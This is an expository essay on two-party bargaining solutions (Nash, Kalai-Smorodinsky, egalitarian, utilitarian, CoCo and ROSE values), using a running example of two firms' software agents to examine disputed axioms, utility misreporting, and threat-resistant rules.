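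Equal gains also have a practical advantage, which is that negotiating in stages doesn't change the final deal. Thomson (2022), in *On the axiomatic theory of bargaining*, reports that Kalai called this axiom "step-by-step negotiations". Suppose A and B first bargain over a pilot project whose possible outcomes lie on the line from (30, 0) to (0, 10), and they will keep the pilot deal if talks on the full project fail. Under the egalitarian rule, they agree on (7.5, 7.5) for the pilot, then add equal gains to reach (40, 40) as before. Under Nash's rule, the pilot deal is (15, 5). This becomes the new disagreement point and moves the final deal from (50, 33.3) to about (53.8, 30.8), so A would have a reason to insist on a pilot.

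### The largest sum

The utilitarian solution maximises x + y. The sums for the three plans are 50, 80 and 100, so it picks A's favourite plan and leaves B with nothing. Lotteries can't do better, because their sums are averages of these three.

B does no worse here than with no agreement, but maximising the sum doesn't guarantee this, because the sum doesn't depend on the disagreement point. If A's favourite plan were worth −10 to B, the sum would be 90, still the largest, and B would be better off refusing. The usual remedy is to consider only outcomes that are no worse than disagreement for either agent. In the −10 example, the best eligible lottery is worth (88, 0).

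Even if the utilities are rescaled before they are added, the result can leave one agent worse off than it would be without a compromise. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) studies how agents with different goals might compromise when they can't communicate. In one example, Treutlein adjusts both agents' utilities to have the same average and spread, then adds them. The outcome with the highest sum is worth −1 to one agent and 3 to the other, whereas each would get 0 without a compromise. Treutlein takes this as a reason to use a bargaining solution instead.

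The best formal argument for maximizing the sum of payoffs is Myerson's (1981) proof, in *Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems*, that any efficient rule satisfying a condition called linearity must be utilitarian. Suppose a fair coin will decide which of two bargaining problems the agents face. They could apply their rule after the coin lands, or they could apply it now to the combined problem, in which a deal specifies what they will do in each case. Linearity requires that they expect the same payoffs either way.

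To see how demanding this is, suppose heads leads to the three-plan example and tails to its mirror image, with A and B swapped. If the agents wait for the toss, Nash's rule gives them (50, 33.3) after heads and (33.3, 50) after tails, an average of about 41.7 each. Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule gives them an average of about 42.9 each, and the egalitarian rule gives them 40. Under any of these three rules, both agents would do better to agree before the toss to carry out A's favourite plan after heads and B's favourite after tails, which is worth 50 to each on average. All four rules choose this deal if the agents apply them before the toss, because the combined problem is symmetric. Only the utilitarian rule also gives them an average of 50 each if they wait.

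After heads, Nash's rule picks a point where B could still give up 1 to raise A's payoff by 1.5. After tails, A could do the same for B. If the agents agree before the toss to make both concessions, each expects to gain. A rule misses a trade like this whenever it picks points with different exchange rates in two problems. An efficient rule that satisfies linearity must therefore use the same exchange rate in every problem, which amounts to maximising a single weighted sum of payoffs, and symmetry makes the weights equal.

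Bachi and Rachmilevitch (2022) completed the result for two agents in *Linear and Utilitarian Choice Functions*, showing that the rules satisfying linearity and weak efficiency are exactly the utilitarian ones that break ties in what they call an egalitarian way. Myerson also considered a weaker timing condition, roughly that nobody should lose by agreeing early. Only the utilitarian and egalitarian rules satisfy this condition together with efficiency and independence.

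Timing arguments are weaker when the agents meet only after the coin has landed. In the three-plan example as it stands, B might reasonably object that it gains nothing from the fact that the positions could have been reversed.

The next table collects the axioms. "Monotonicity, same maxima" is the version that holds each agent's largest possible gain fixed.

| Axiom | Nash | Kalai-Smorodinsky | Egalitarian | Utilitarian |
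|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | Yes | Yes | Weak form | Yes |
| Symmetry | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if ties are split evenly |
| Scale invariance | Yes | Yes | Zero point only | Zero point only |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Monotonicity, same maxima | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Strong monotonicity | No | No | Yes | No |
| Linearity | No | No | No | Yes |

### When the rules agree, and when their order changes

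If the buyer and seller of the used car value each extra dollar equally, the problem is symmetric, and all four rules can recommend a price of 750 dollars, halfway between the two people's limits. The utilitarian rule needs an even-handed tie-break to select 750 dollars, because every price between the limits gives the same total gain. All four rules agree on any symmetric problem, provided that ties are broken in the same even-handed way.

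The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules also agree whenever the Pareto frontier is a straight line with one agent getting only its disagreement payoff at each end. Rescaling makes such a problem symmetric, and both rules are scale invariant, so both choose the midpoint. Without the middle plan, for instance, the frontier would run straight from (0, 50) to (100, 0), and both rules would choose (50, 25). The egalitarian solution would be (33.3, 33.3), and the utilitarian solution would still be (100, 0).

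The two rules can choose different divisions if the straight frontier stops before one agent is down to its disagreement payoff. Without B's favourite plan, for example, the frontier is still a single straight line, but it starts at (40, 40), where A is already well above its disagreement payoff. On this frontier, the two rules choose (50, 33.3) and (62.5, 25).

Small changes to the three-plan example can reorder the results. Here are the choices after two such changes, with payoffs in the original units.

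| Solution | Original example | B's utility in units half the size | With a fourth plan worth (80, 30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian | (40, 40) | (57.1, 28.6) | (40, 40) |
| Nash | (50, 33.3) | (50, 33.3) | (80, 30) |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | (57.1, 28.6) | (57.1, 28.6) | (66.7, 33.3) |
| Utilitarian | (100, 0) | (40, 40) | (80, 30) |

Doubling B's numbers changes the sums for the three plans to 100, 120 and 100, so the utilitarian solution moves to the middle plan. Equal gains now require B to accept less. The utilitarian rule is now the best of the four for B, and the egalitarian rule is tied for the worst. Whether an egalitarian rule protects the weaker party therefore depends on the units used to measure each party's gains.

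The fourth plan changes which of the two scale-invariant rules is better for A, from Kalai and Smorodinsky's to Nash's. Neither rule reliably favours the agent with more to gain, because the result depends on the shape of the frontier.

Attitudes to risk can change that shape. In an example from Kıbrıs, the European Union and a country applying to join it negotiate the country's tariff on European imports. The country wants a high tariff and the Union wants a low one. If both sides' utilities change in direct proportion to the tariff, by equal amounts, Nash's rule and Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule both set it at 50 percent. If the country becomes more averse to risk, Nash's rule sets it at 33 percent and Kalai and Smorodinsky's at 38 percent. In general, under both rules, an agent gains when its opponent becomes more averse to risk.

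Other rules include ROSE, a recent one meant to resist threats, and the Equal Area rule, which Kıbrıs describes. The Equal Area rule chooses the efficient outcome where the outcomes better for one agent cover the same area on the graph as those better for the other. In the three-plan example, it chooses (55, 30), which is between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions.

### Weighted Nash solutions

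Dropping symmetry from Nash's axioms leaves a family of rules that each maximise (x − d_A)^p × (y − d_B)^(1 − p), where A's weight p is between 0 and 1 and B's weight is 1 − p. Equal weights give the ordinary Nash solution. *An Asymmetric Kalai-Smorodinsky Solution* credits the weighted version to John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, who characterised it in 1972, and derives a similar family for Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule.

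When the agents divide a fixed sum that both value in proportion to its size, their shares equal their weights, so A gets 70 percent when p = 0.7. In the three-plan example, A gets 100p as long as p is at least 0.4, so p = 0.7 gives (70, 20). For p between 0.2 and 0.4, the outcome is the middle plan, because the frontier has a corner there. As p falls below 0.2, the outcome moves towards B's favourite.

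The weights are usually interpreted as bargaining power, which is vague. Vartiainen gives them a more definite meaning in a model where the agents take turns making offers and dislike delay. If offers can follow one another quickly, the agents' weights are inversely proportional to the rates at which they discount the future. An agent that discounts at 2 percent a period, facing one that discounts at 1 percent, has a weight of one third. In the three-plan example, the agents agree on the middle plan if A has the 2 percent rate, and on about (66.7, 22.2) if B does.

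Every efficient outcome in the example is the weighted Nash solution for some value of p, from B's favourite plan at p = 0 to A's favourite at p = 1. A designer who chooses the weights freely is therefore choosing the division, and needs an independent reason for that choice, such as a measured difference in patience.

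## Which axioms are disputed, and what hangs on each?

Theorists have argued mostly about one of Nash's four axioms, independence of irrelevant alternatives. *Stability, Fairness and random walks* (2017) describes the other three (efficiency, symmetry and scale invariance) as "exceedingly natural" and essentially unchallenged. This is roughly true among economists who share Nash's view of utility, but anyone who favours equal gains or the largest sum rejects scale invariance. Symmetry and efficiency also seem more open to dispute when the bargainers are programs that somebody designed and can copy.

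### Scale invariance

The case for scale invariance is that the units of utility are arbitrary. B's designer could double every payoff in B's program without changing what B would do. But measured in the original units, doubling cuts B's egalitarian share from 40 to 28.6 and raises its utilitarian share from 0 to 40. Halving the payoffs instead raises B's egalitarian share to 44.4 and cuts A's to 22.2. Multiplying the original payoffs by more than 4 makes the utilitarian rule choose B's favourite plan. A designer can therefore gain under either rule by rescaling the payoffs. A can read the payoffs in B's code but can't accuse B of lying, because every rescaled version describes B's preferences equally well.

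Scale invariance ignores the units of the payoffs, but most ideas of fairness need them. Suppose B's firm will close without the project, while A's firm would barely notice the loss. This difference can affect the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions only if it changes a firm's preferences among lotteries. *The Nash Bargaining Solution and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (Rachmilevitch, 2012) traces the dispute to two readings of the payoffs. If they are "meaningless numbers", as on Nash's reading, there is no reason to equate or add them. Both operations make sense if the payoffs instead measure willingness to pay on a common scale. *Weak independence of irrelevant alternatives and generalized Nash bargaining solutions* (Nakamura, 2025) similarly argues that scale invariance becomes the doubtful axiom if the parties already have a welfare function from outside the problem.

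Rachmilevitch also defends scale invariance in a way that works even if utilities are comparable. When two people divide a pie, the axiom (together with efficiency) makes each person's share independent of how intensely the other wants the pie. Nobody can then take a larger share just because the other person is willing to pay little. This is attractive if that person is willing to pay little because they are poor. But the axiom also rules out giving more to someone who needs it more.

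The two camps are closer than they look. Rachmilevitch considers rules that guarantee each agent at least the smallest of its payoffs under the utilitarian, egalitarian and equal-loss solutions. The equal-loss solution is the efficient outcome at which both agents fall equally short of their maximum payoffs. In the three-plan example, it is (70, 20). For a scale-invariant rule, the guarantee must hold whatever units each agent's payoff is measured in, which is very demanding. If a scale-invariant rule that meets it is also continuous, it always gives each of two agents at least the smaller of its Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky payoffs. In the example, that is 50 for A and 28.6 for B.

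### Choosing a common scale

If the agents want to compare their gains, they have to agree on an exchange rate between their utilities. The simplest method is range normalisation, which sets each agent's worst outcome to 0 and its best to 1. For A and B, this amounts to doubling B's numbers. The economist Amartya Sen objected that other methods are just as even-handed, such as setting the worst outcome to 0 and making each agent's utilities add up to 1. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, prefer variance normalisation, which gives both agents' utilities the same spread around their average.

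The table applies each method to the three plans and no agreement, counting each of the four once. Payoffs are in the original units.

| Method | B's numbers multiplied by | Equal gains | Largest sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | (40, 40) | (100, 0) |
| Sen's alternative | 1.56 | (50.9, 32.7) | (40, 40) |
| Variance | 1.80 | (54.5, 30.3) | (40, 40) |
| Range | 2 | (57.1, 28.6) | (40, 40) |

Equal gains after range normalisation is the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution here. *Normalising utility as willingness to pay* interprets scales like this one as measuring how much an agent would pay to move from the default to full control of the decision. Range normalisation therefore assumes that full control is worth the same to every agent, which is hard to believe when one agent places grocery orders and another negotiates hospital budgets.

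The argument for variance normalisation is that it gives everyone "equal say". Treutlein explains that this means each party is equally likely, under fairly strong assumptions of ignorance, to change which option comes out best. However, the result depends on how the options are listed. If A's firm splits its favourite plan into three nearly identical versions, the equal-gains outcome moves from (54.5, 30.3) to about (58.5, 27.6). *Intertheoretic utility comparison* applies the same statistics to all the policies an agent could follow, but this requires a probability for each policy, and whoever chooses those probabilities has some control over the exchange rate.

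One could also normalise across every situation an agent might face, weighting each by its probability. MacAskill and colleagues favour this because normalising each decision separately can produce cycles, in which the method ranks X above Y, Y above Z and Z above X. But it has an odd effect on bargaining when the project is a tiny part of what B's firm cares about and A's firm does little else. B's payoffs from the project are then small compared with A's, so they have little effect on which division gives the largest sum. Equal gains gives B a larger share, because raising B's payoff by one unit takes more of the surplus.

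Money is a more natural scale for two firms, especially if they can pay each other. Suppose each unit of utility is worth a thousand dollars to either firm. They could carry out A's favourite plan and have A's firm pay B's firm 50,000 dollars, which would leave them at (50, 50). Payments turn the Pareto frontier into the line x + y = 100, and all four bargaining solutions then give (50, 50), if the utilitarian rule breaks ties evenly. Side payments therefore remove much of the dispute, but they don't help agents whose principals can't pay or who want things that money can't buy. Using money as the scale also counts a dollar equally for a rich principal and a poor one.

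Finally, the agents can derive an exchange rate from the bargaining problem itself. Shapley (1967), in *Utility Comparison and the Theory of Games*, argues that bargaining already involves comparing utilities, because the parties must decide how badly they want things as well as what they want. These comparisons may aim at the largest total or at a fair division. John Harsanyi showed in 1959 that there is always a scale on which the two aims agree, and the outcome is then the Nash solution. In the three-plan example, this scale multiplies B's numbers by 1.5. The Nash solution then gives each agent 50, and no outcome has a sum above 100. However, the rate of 1.5 is just the slope of the frontier between the middle plan and A's favourite, so it reflects how easily the agents can trade B's payoff for A's, not whose gains matter more.

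### Independence against monotonicity

Kalai and Smorodinsky gave a simple example against Nash's rule. Two players can reach (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.75, 0.75) or any lottery over these, and both get 0 if they fail to agree. By symmetry, both should get 0.75. Now add an outcome worth (1, 0.7). For almost every payoff to player 1, player 2 can now get more. If player 1 gets 0.9, for instance, player 2's maximum rises from 0.3 to 0.73. Yet the Nash solution moves to (1, 0.7), which lowers player 2's payoff. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution instead gives both players about 0.77.

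A defender of Nash's product rule could answer that player 1's options improved much more. Moving from the old agreement to the new one lowers player 2's payoff by about 7 percent and raises player 1's by about 33 percent, and the rule compares these proportional changes. But if player 2 discovers the new outcome, it still has an incentive to keep quiet.

Nakamura says the usual criticism of independence is that it keeps the choice fixed even when removing options changes the parties' bargaining power. Suppose a regulator caps B's payoff at 33.3. The Nash solution (50, 33.3) is still available, so it doesn't change. B now gets its maximum, while A gets only half of its own. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution shifts to (66.7, 22.2).

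However, a rule that depends on unused options gives agents a reason to invent them. Suppose B's firm proposes a fourth plan that is worth 60 to B and nothing to A. Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, this raises B's payoff from 28.6 to 31.6 and lowers A's from 57.1 to 52.6, although the agents still choose a lottery between the middle plan and A's favourite. Under Nash's rule, the new plan changes neither payoff. Software can easily generate such proposals, but checking whether a firm could carry them out is harder than reading its agent's code.

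Independence discourages padding the list of options, and monotonicity discourages hiding good ones. Hiding seems worse because it can destroy part of the surplus, whereas padding mostly redistributes it, but padding is probably easier. *Bridging the gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky bargaining solutions* points out that the usual kinds of rule can't satisfy both axioms. The egalitarian solution does, but only by giving up scale invariance.

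Someone who rejects independence can still accept the Nash solution, because it also follows from other sets of axioms. Treutlein finds Lensberg's stability axiom very appealing. It concerns what happens when some parties take their payoffs and leave. Rachmilevitch reports a 2007 theorem by Geoffroy de Clippel that derives the solution for two agents from two conditions. Each agent must get at least what it would expect if a fair coin decided who dictates the deal, and the agreement must stay the same if the fallback moves part of the way towards it. For example, the Nash solution is still (50, 33.3) if the fallback rises from (0, 0) to (25, 16.7). *A coco theory for cooperative bargaining* (2025) derives the solution from scale invariance and one new axiom, which is based on a way of splitting a bargaining problem into parts.

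Nakamura instead weakens independence so that it applies only when all the players have the same maximum, both before and after the options shrink. This allows a family of rules ranging from Nash's to Kalai and Smorodinsky's. The paper also covers cases where the parties can't use lotteries. If A and B had to choose one of the three plans without a lottery, the Nash, Kalai-Smorodinsky and egalitarian rules would all give the middle plan. In this example, the three rules differ only in how much of a gamble they add to that plan when lotteries are allowed.

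### What should count as a difference between the agents?

Symmetry requires equal payoffs only when the problem looks the same from both sides, so it sounds hard to reject. It is more demanding when combined with scale invariance. Without the middle plan, for example, symmetry, scale invariance and efficiency together require (50, 25), even if B's principal is destitute or did most of the work that made the project possible.

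Need and past work don't appear in the payoffs. Kıbrıs uses the term "welfarism" for the assumption that only payoffs matter, and notes that critics such as the economist John Roemer have attacked it. A designer who thinks need or past work should count can use a weighted rule, but has to justify the weights to the other side.

Contributions are easier to account for in larger groups. Treutlein worries about parties who put in little and gain a lot, and suggests requiring that no subgroup could do better by leaving and cooperating on its own. With two agents, this requirement doesn't help decide how to divide the surplus, because neither can carry out the project without the other. In that sense, each contributes all of the surplus.

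Copies raise a problem that human bargainers don't have. In another of Treutlein's examples, three agents divide one unit of surplus between two goals. Two of the agents share a goal, so both benefit in full from whatever goes to it. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule gives each goal half. Nash's rule gives the shared goal two thirds, because that goal counts twice in the product the rule maximizes. Treutlein prefers Nash's division because three agents with three different goals would have received a third each.

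That seems reasonable if the three agents stand for three people. But if every running program counts as a bargainer, A's firm can get more by starting more programs. With nine copies of A against one of B, Nash's rule gives (90, 6.7) in the three-plan example, the same result as giving A a weight of 0.9 in the weighted rule. Kalai (1977) studied this connection between weights and replicated bargainers in *Non-Symmetric Nash Solutions for Replications of 2-Person Bargaining*. Counting principals instead of programs would stop A's firm from gaining this way, but we would still have to decide whether a cooperative with a thousand members is one principal or a thousand. One could also argue that the numbers are irrelevant because each side has exactly one veto, however many people or programs are behind it.

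### Why give up efficiency?

Efficiency looks like a safe axiom, because it is hard to see why two agents would knowingly settle for an outcome when another is better for both. It looks even safer given a result Treutlein mentions, which derives efficiency from scale invariance, independence and the requirement that both agents gain something from the deal.

To see why, suppose a rule chose (25, 16.7) in the three-plan example, which is half of the Nash solution. Now halve all the payoffs. Scale invariance requires the rule to choose half as much as before, or (12.5, 8.3). But the halved problem fits inside the original and still contains (25, 16.7), so independence requires the rule to choose that point again, which contradicts scale invariance. The same argument rules out any inefficient choice at which both agents gain.

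The case for giving up efficiency concerns how agents respond to opponents who may be greedy. If B's program accepts any efficient deal that beats no agreement, A's designer can write a program that insists on (97, 2). B's designer might therefore prefer a program that refuses such offers. B loses only 2 by refusing, while A loses 97, so A's designer has good reason to ask for less if they expect refusal. If they don't expect it, the two programs throw away the whole surplus. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* describes a fundamental trade-off between being hard to exploit and cooperating reliably, and argues that some bargaining failures will remain because of it. This is a reason to allow waste in an agent's response to demands it considers unfair, but not a reason for an arbitrator to recommend waste.

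### Designing an agent's preferences

All of these rules take the agents' utilities as given, but a designer can choose which utility function to write into an agent. Under the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules, an agent usually does worse if it is more averse to risk. Nash's rule depends on the fraction of its utility that each agent would lose by accepting a slightly smaller share. A risk-averse agent's utility rises steeply at first and then flattens out, so once it has a decent share, it loses only a small fraction of its utility by giving up a little more. The rule therefore gives it a smaller share.

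Kıbrıs models the tariff negotiation between the European Union and a candidate country as a game in which each side declares a risk-neutral or risk-averse utility function, and Nash's rule then sets the tariff. If a side declares risk aversion, the tariff moves about 17 percentage points against it, whatever the other side declares, so each side does better to declare risk neutrality.

If everyone knows how the parties rank the outcomes, and the parties can lie only about their attitudes to risk, each does best under Nash's rule by claiming as little risk aversion as it can. They then divide a single good equally. *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem* (Sobel 1981) considers several goods and a class of rules that includes both Nash's and Kalai and Smorodinsky's. When both parties can lie, one equilibrium is the division they would reach if they started with equal incomes and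 traded at market prices. This division depends on their true preferences but is the same under every rule in the class, so the choice between the axioms may matter less than it seems if both sides can misreport freely.

In the three-plan example, A can gain by understating the value of the middle plan. If A's designer enters 25 instead of 40, A looks more willing to gamble on its favourite plan, and Nash's rule raises that plan's probability from one sixth to one third. A's true payoff rises from 50 to 60, and B's falls from 33.3 to 26.7. B can't gain this way under Nash's rule, because the lottery is the same for any value between 30 and 50 that B's designer enters for the middle plan. Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, B can gain too. Entering 35 instead of 40 raises B's true payoff from 28.6 to 30.8.

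Exaggerating too much can backfire. If A's designer enters 15, the middle plan looks worse than a lottery between the two extreme plans, and Nash's rule selects a fair coin toss between them. The toss is really worth 50 to A and 25 to B, so compared with honest reporting, A gains nothing and B loses 8.3. The outcome is efficient only for the stated utilities.

Bolder bargainers usually get better terms, but there are exceptions. Roth and Rothblum (1982) show in *Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes* that when an agreement might leave a party worse off than no deal, that party may get better terms by being more risk-averse. This can't happen in the three-plan example, where nothing is worse than no agreement. Martin Osborne modelled bargaining as a contest in which each side holds out without knowing the other's preferences, and found that a bargainer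 may want to seem more risk-averse than it is.

Rausser and Simon (2016), in *Nash bargaining and risk aversion*, argue that the usual result, that risk aversion weakens a bargainer, is fragile even under the standard assumptions. They prove that for any bargainer there is another who is tougher against every opponent, yet more averse to every risk except those involving a breakdown of talks or a comparably bad deal. A designer who wants a tough agent should therefore focus on making it willing to risk those outcomes, and can let it be as cautious about other risks as its principal likes.

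Reading the code gives only limited protection against all this. It would expose a program that states one utility function and uses another to make its decisions. But A's designer can build an agent that does value the middle plan at 25. B will find no lie in the code, because 25 is the agent's true valuation, though not that of A's firm. Transparency may even help A's designer, since B can verify that A will act on these preferences. To detect the misrepresentation, B would need evidence about A's firm, such as its accounts or the deals it has accepted before.

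A rule could also avoid the problem by ignoring the strength of preferences and using only each agent's ranking of the outcomes. Kıbrıs reports a 1969 theorem by Lloyd Shapley showing that, when two agents face a continuous range of outcomes, the only such rules either let one agent dictate or always choose no agreement. With a short list of plans and no lotteries, other rules are possible. A and B rank the three plans in opposite orders, so they could agree to choose the plan in the middle of both rankings. But then A's firm would gain by splitting its favourite plan into three slightly different ones, which would put one of them in the middle.

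## Should the ability to threaten change the division?

An agent can get a better deal, without lying about its preferences or changing them, by making disagreement worse for the other side. This works because the Nash, Kalai-Smorodinsky and egalitarian solutions all divide the gains over the disagreement point.

Suppose A finds a way to damage B's business if the talks fail. This would lower B's fallback from 0 to −40 and leave A's unchanged. The three plans are worth the same as before, but Nash's rule now maximizes x(y + 40) instead of xy, which moves the outcome from (50, 33.3) to (80, 13.3). The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution moves from (57.1, 28.6) to (68.1, 21.3), and the egalitarian solution from (40, 40) to (64, 24). The utilitarian solution doesn't depend on the fallback, so it still gives A everything.

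Under Nash's rule, each unit of harm that A can threaten raises A's payoff by 0.75 and lowers B's by 0.5. A threat of about 67 units is enough to get A its favourite plan outright.

A threat can benefit the agent that makes it even if carrying it out would hurt that agent. If A would have to lose 50 to hurt B by 40, the fallback is (−50, −40) and Nash's rule gives (55, 30), which is still better for A than 50. A would have no reason to carry out the threat once talks had failed, so B might doubt it if A were human, but B can't doubt it if A is a program whose code B has read. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that the ability to make credible commitments, which helps agents trust each other, may also make extortion easier. In one of its examples, ransomware becomes more effective if the hacker can credibly commit to restoring the victim's data after payment.

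### When both sides choose their threats

Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, extended his theory to situations like this. In the first stage of his model, each player declares what it will do if negotiations break down. The two declarations determine the disagreement point. In the second stage, the players divide the gains over that point by Nash's original rule. Each player anticipates the second stage, so it chooses its threat only for the effect on the final deal.

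If B can also hurt A, by up to 60, both agents choose their strongest threats and the fallback becomes (−60, −40). Nash's rule then gives (50, 33.3), the same division as when neither could harm the other. The threats cancel out, but if talks break down, the agents now harm each other as well as losing the project.

Nash's model assumes that the players will carry out their threats. In *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, Abreu and Pearce (2015) reach similar results for players who meet repeatedly and can sign contracts, a setting where enforcing threats is much less of a problem.

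The model becomes simple if the players can pay each other and value money equally. Let s be the largest total they can achieve, and let d be the first player's lead if each player cared only about finishing as far ahead of the other as possible and both played optimally. The first player gets (s + d)/2 and the second gets (s − d)/2. Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited*, call this the cooperative-competitive or CoCo value, because it splits every game into a part where the players' interests are opposed and a part where they are identical. They show that the other major solutions for games with threats give the same division when side payments are possible.

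In one example, two hot-dog vendors each choose between an airport with 80 customers and a beach with 200. Vendor 1 makes $3 per customer and vendor 2 makes $1. If they choose the same place, they share its customers equally.

| | Vendor 2 at airport | Vendor 2 at beach |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor 1 at airport | 120, 40 | 240, 200 |
| Vendor 1 at beach | 600, 80 | 300, 100 |

Without a deal, both vendors go to the beach, where vendor 1 earns 300 and vendor 2 earns 100. The largest total is 680, with vendor 1 at the beach and vendor 2 at the airport. In the contest over who finishes ahead, both choose the beach and vendor 1 leads by 200. The CoCo value is therefore 440 for vendor 1 and 240 for vendor 2. To reach this division, vendor 2 goes to the airport, earns 80, and gets another 160 from vendor 1.

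That seems reasonable, partly because each vendor would go to the beach anyway. But the same formula also rewards malice, because A gains half the harm it can threaten, however large. If A and B can pay each other, the total is 100 and the CoCo value is (50, 50). If A can also threaten to hurt B by 40, the value becomes (70, 30). Diffractor objects in *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)* that this gives everyone a reason to invent ever nastier ways to hurt others, even if nobody plans to use them.

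### Should a rule reward the power to do harm?

The case for letting threats count is that they reflect real power. *Cooperative Strategic Games* (Kohlberg and Neyman, 2017) uses a many-player version of the CoCo value to estimate what a position is worth, including any bribes it could attract. If many producers need one regulator's approval, the regulator's position is worth 25 percent of their total output. That falls to about 6 percent if the expected punishment for wrongly refusing approval equals half of the lost output. Someone who wants to reduce corruption needs numbers like these, and a rule that ignored threats couldn't provide them.

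Power also affects which rules agents will accept. A designer who expects A to get 80 by threatening B has little reason to adopt a rule that gives A less. But A gets 80 only if B gives in, and B's designer can write a program that ignores the threat. A's designer can also write a program that carries out the threat even if B ignores it. As a commenter on *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* points out, both sides have the same incentive to choose a strategy that doesn't depend on the other's. Unless something breaks this symmetry, we can't conclude that capable agents won't threaten each other. Cooperation among potential victims might break it, but other factors may favour the threatener.

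The strongest objection to Nash's model is that a player can end up worse off than if no deal had been possible. In an example from Treutlein, two players each get 3 if each responds to the other in its own interest. Player 2 has another option that would lower its own payoff to 2 and player 1's to −3. With this as the fallback, Nash's rule gives player 1 only 2.5 and player 2 4.75. Player 1 would do better to avoid the negotiations, if it could. Treutlein suggests that rational agents should refuse to treat such a threat as the baseline for measuring gains.

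To follow this advice, an agent has to know what counts as a threat. A bank that says it will repossess a house unless the owner pays the mortgage isn't making a threat in the relevant sense, because repossession is in the bank's own interest. Another commenter on the same post therefore proposes that a warning is just a promise if the speaker loses nothing by carrying it out. But A would lose nothing by carrying out its threat to B, and its only reason to hurt B is to get a better deal. A test of motive handles this case better, although A's designer could get around it by building an agent that enjoys hurting B. B could see this preference in A's code, but not why the designer put it there.

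### Other choices of fallback

One alternative is to limit the fallback to what each agent would do in its own interest if it expected no deal, which means the disagreement point must be an equilibrium. Diffractor suggests this, preferably with an equilibrium in which the players can coordinate their random choices, but notes that there are usually many equilibria. This is a serious problem for A and B, because agreeing on any of the three plans can be an equilibrium. They would have to bargain over the fallback first. A commenter adds that agents would have an incentive to change their preferences beforehand to get a better equilibrium.

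The fallback could instead depend on rights. The philosopher John Rawls objected that Nash's theory gives an advantage to whoever can make the better threats. *Justice as Optimific Bargaining* responds by deriving the fallbacks from a moral rule that equalises bargaining power. If B has a right not to be harmed, its fallback stays at 0 even if A could harm it. This works well where courts or a shared platform enforce the right, but otherwise A may not respect it.

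The choice is harder still when the parties never interact. Treutlein mainly studies cooperation between agents in distant parts of a large universe, who can't communicate or affect each other. If their reasoning is similar enough, each may treat its own decision to help as evidence that the others will help too. They still need to settle on a compromise, but they don't negotiate, so it isn't clear what "no agreement" means.

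If the fallback is for each agent to pursue its own goals locally, which is the obvious choice, a stable compromise can be impossible with three or more agents. In one of Treutlein's examples, agents 1 and 2 get 5 each under this fallback and agent 3 gets 15, because agent 3 happens to benefit from what the others do. But agents 1 and 2 could cooperate and get 8 each, leaving agent 3 with 5. No outcome gives agents 1 and 2 at least 8 each and agent 3 at least 15. Treutlein therefore suggests using instead the most an agent can secure when the others form whatever efficient compromises are worst for it. This fallback allows for the others leaving an agent out, but not for their hurting it on purpose. Explicit threats can't occur in this setting, so he thinks they should matter even less here than in ordinary bargaining.

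### The ROSE value

In 2022 the pseudonymous researcher Diffractor proposed the ROSE ("random-order surplus extraction") value, a rule designed to resist threats. The rule is easiest to understand when only one side can act and the other can only pay.

Suppose a factory chooses among three processes, and a village downstream can offer it money.

| Process | Factory | Village |
|---|---|---|
| Factory's favourite | 50 | 10 |
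| Clean | 20 | 70 |
| Deliberate dumping | 40 | −100 |

The clean process has the largest total, 90. Under the ROSE value, the village pays the factory 30 to use it, which is just enough to give the factory the 50 it could get on its own and leaves the village with 40. Under the CoCo value, the factory would threaten to dump waste and end up with 115, while the village would get −25.

Diffractor proves that in one-sided cases like this, only the ROSE value satisfies five axioms. The first four require that neither side gets less than it can guarantee itself, that the outcome is efficient, that adding duplicates or mixtures of existing options changes nothing, and that the side that acts never loses by having more options. The fifth, threat resistance, requires that the outcome stay the same if the players are given imaginary buttons that destroy payoffs without reducing the presser's own,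 however powerful the buttons are.

The proof changes the factory's options step by step.

1. Give the factory only the clean process and a special button that pays the factory 50 and the village 40. The factory can guarantee itself 50, the village gets at least 40 whatever happens, and the total can't exceed 90. The outcome must be 50 and 40.
2. Let the factory also destroy any amount of its own payoff or the village's. By threat resistance, the outcome stays the same.
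3. Add the factory's favourite process and dumping. Neither gives either side more than the special button does, so the factory could already get the same results by pressing the button and then destroying some payoff. These options are duplicates and change nothing.
4. Take away the special button and the power to destroy. The factory has lost options, so it can't get more than 50, but its favourite process still guarantees it 50. By efficiency, the village gets the remaining 40. The factory now has exactly its original three processes.

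One reader objected that under this rule, a customer would have to pay a baker only a cent for a loaf that is already baked and would otherwise be thrown away. The same reader suggested that the baker could agree on a price before baking. That works for bread, but the example shows that the rule can leave the side that acts with almost none of the surplus.

When both sides can act, the ROSE value averages over who commits first. Suppose vendor 1 commits first and goes to the beach. Vendor 2 would earn 100 if it went there too, so vendor 1 pays it 20 to go to the airport, which leaves them with 580 and 100. If vendor 2 commits first, it goes to the beach and pays vendor 1 60 to go to the airport. This brings vendor 1 up to the 300 it would make by joining vendor 2 at the beach, and vendor 2 keeps 140. But this arrangement totals only 440, so vendor 1 offers to switch to the best arrangement,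 which totals 680, and still give vendor 2 its 140. Vendor 1 then gets 540. The average over the two orders is 560 for vendor 1 and 120 for vendor 2.

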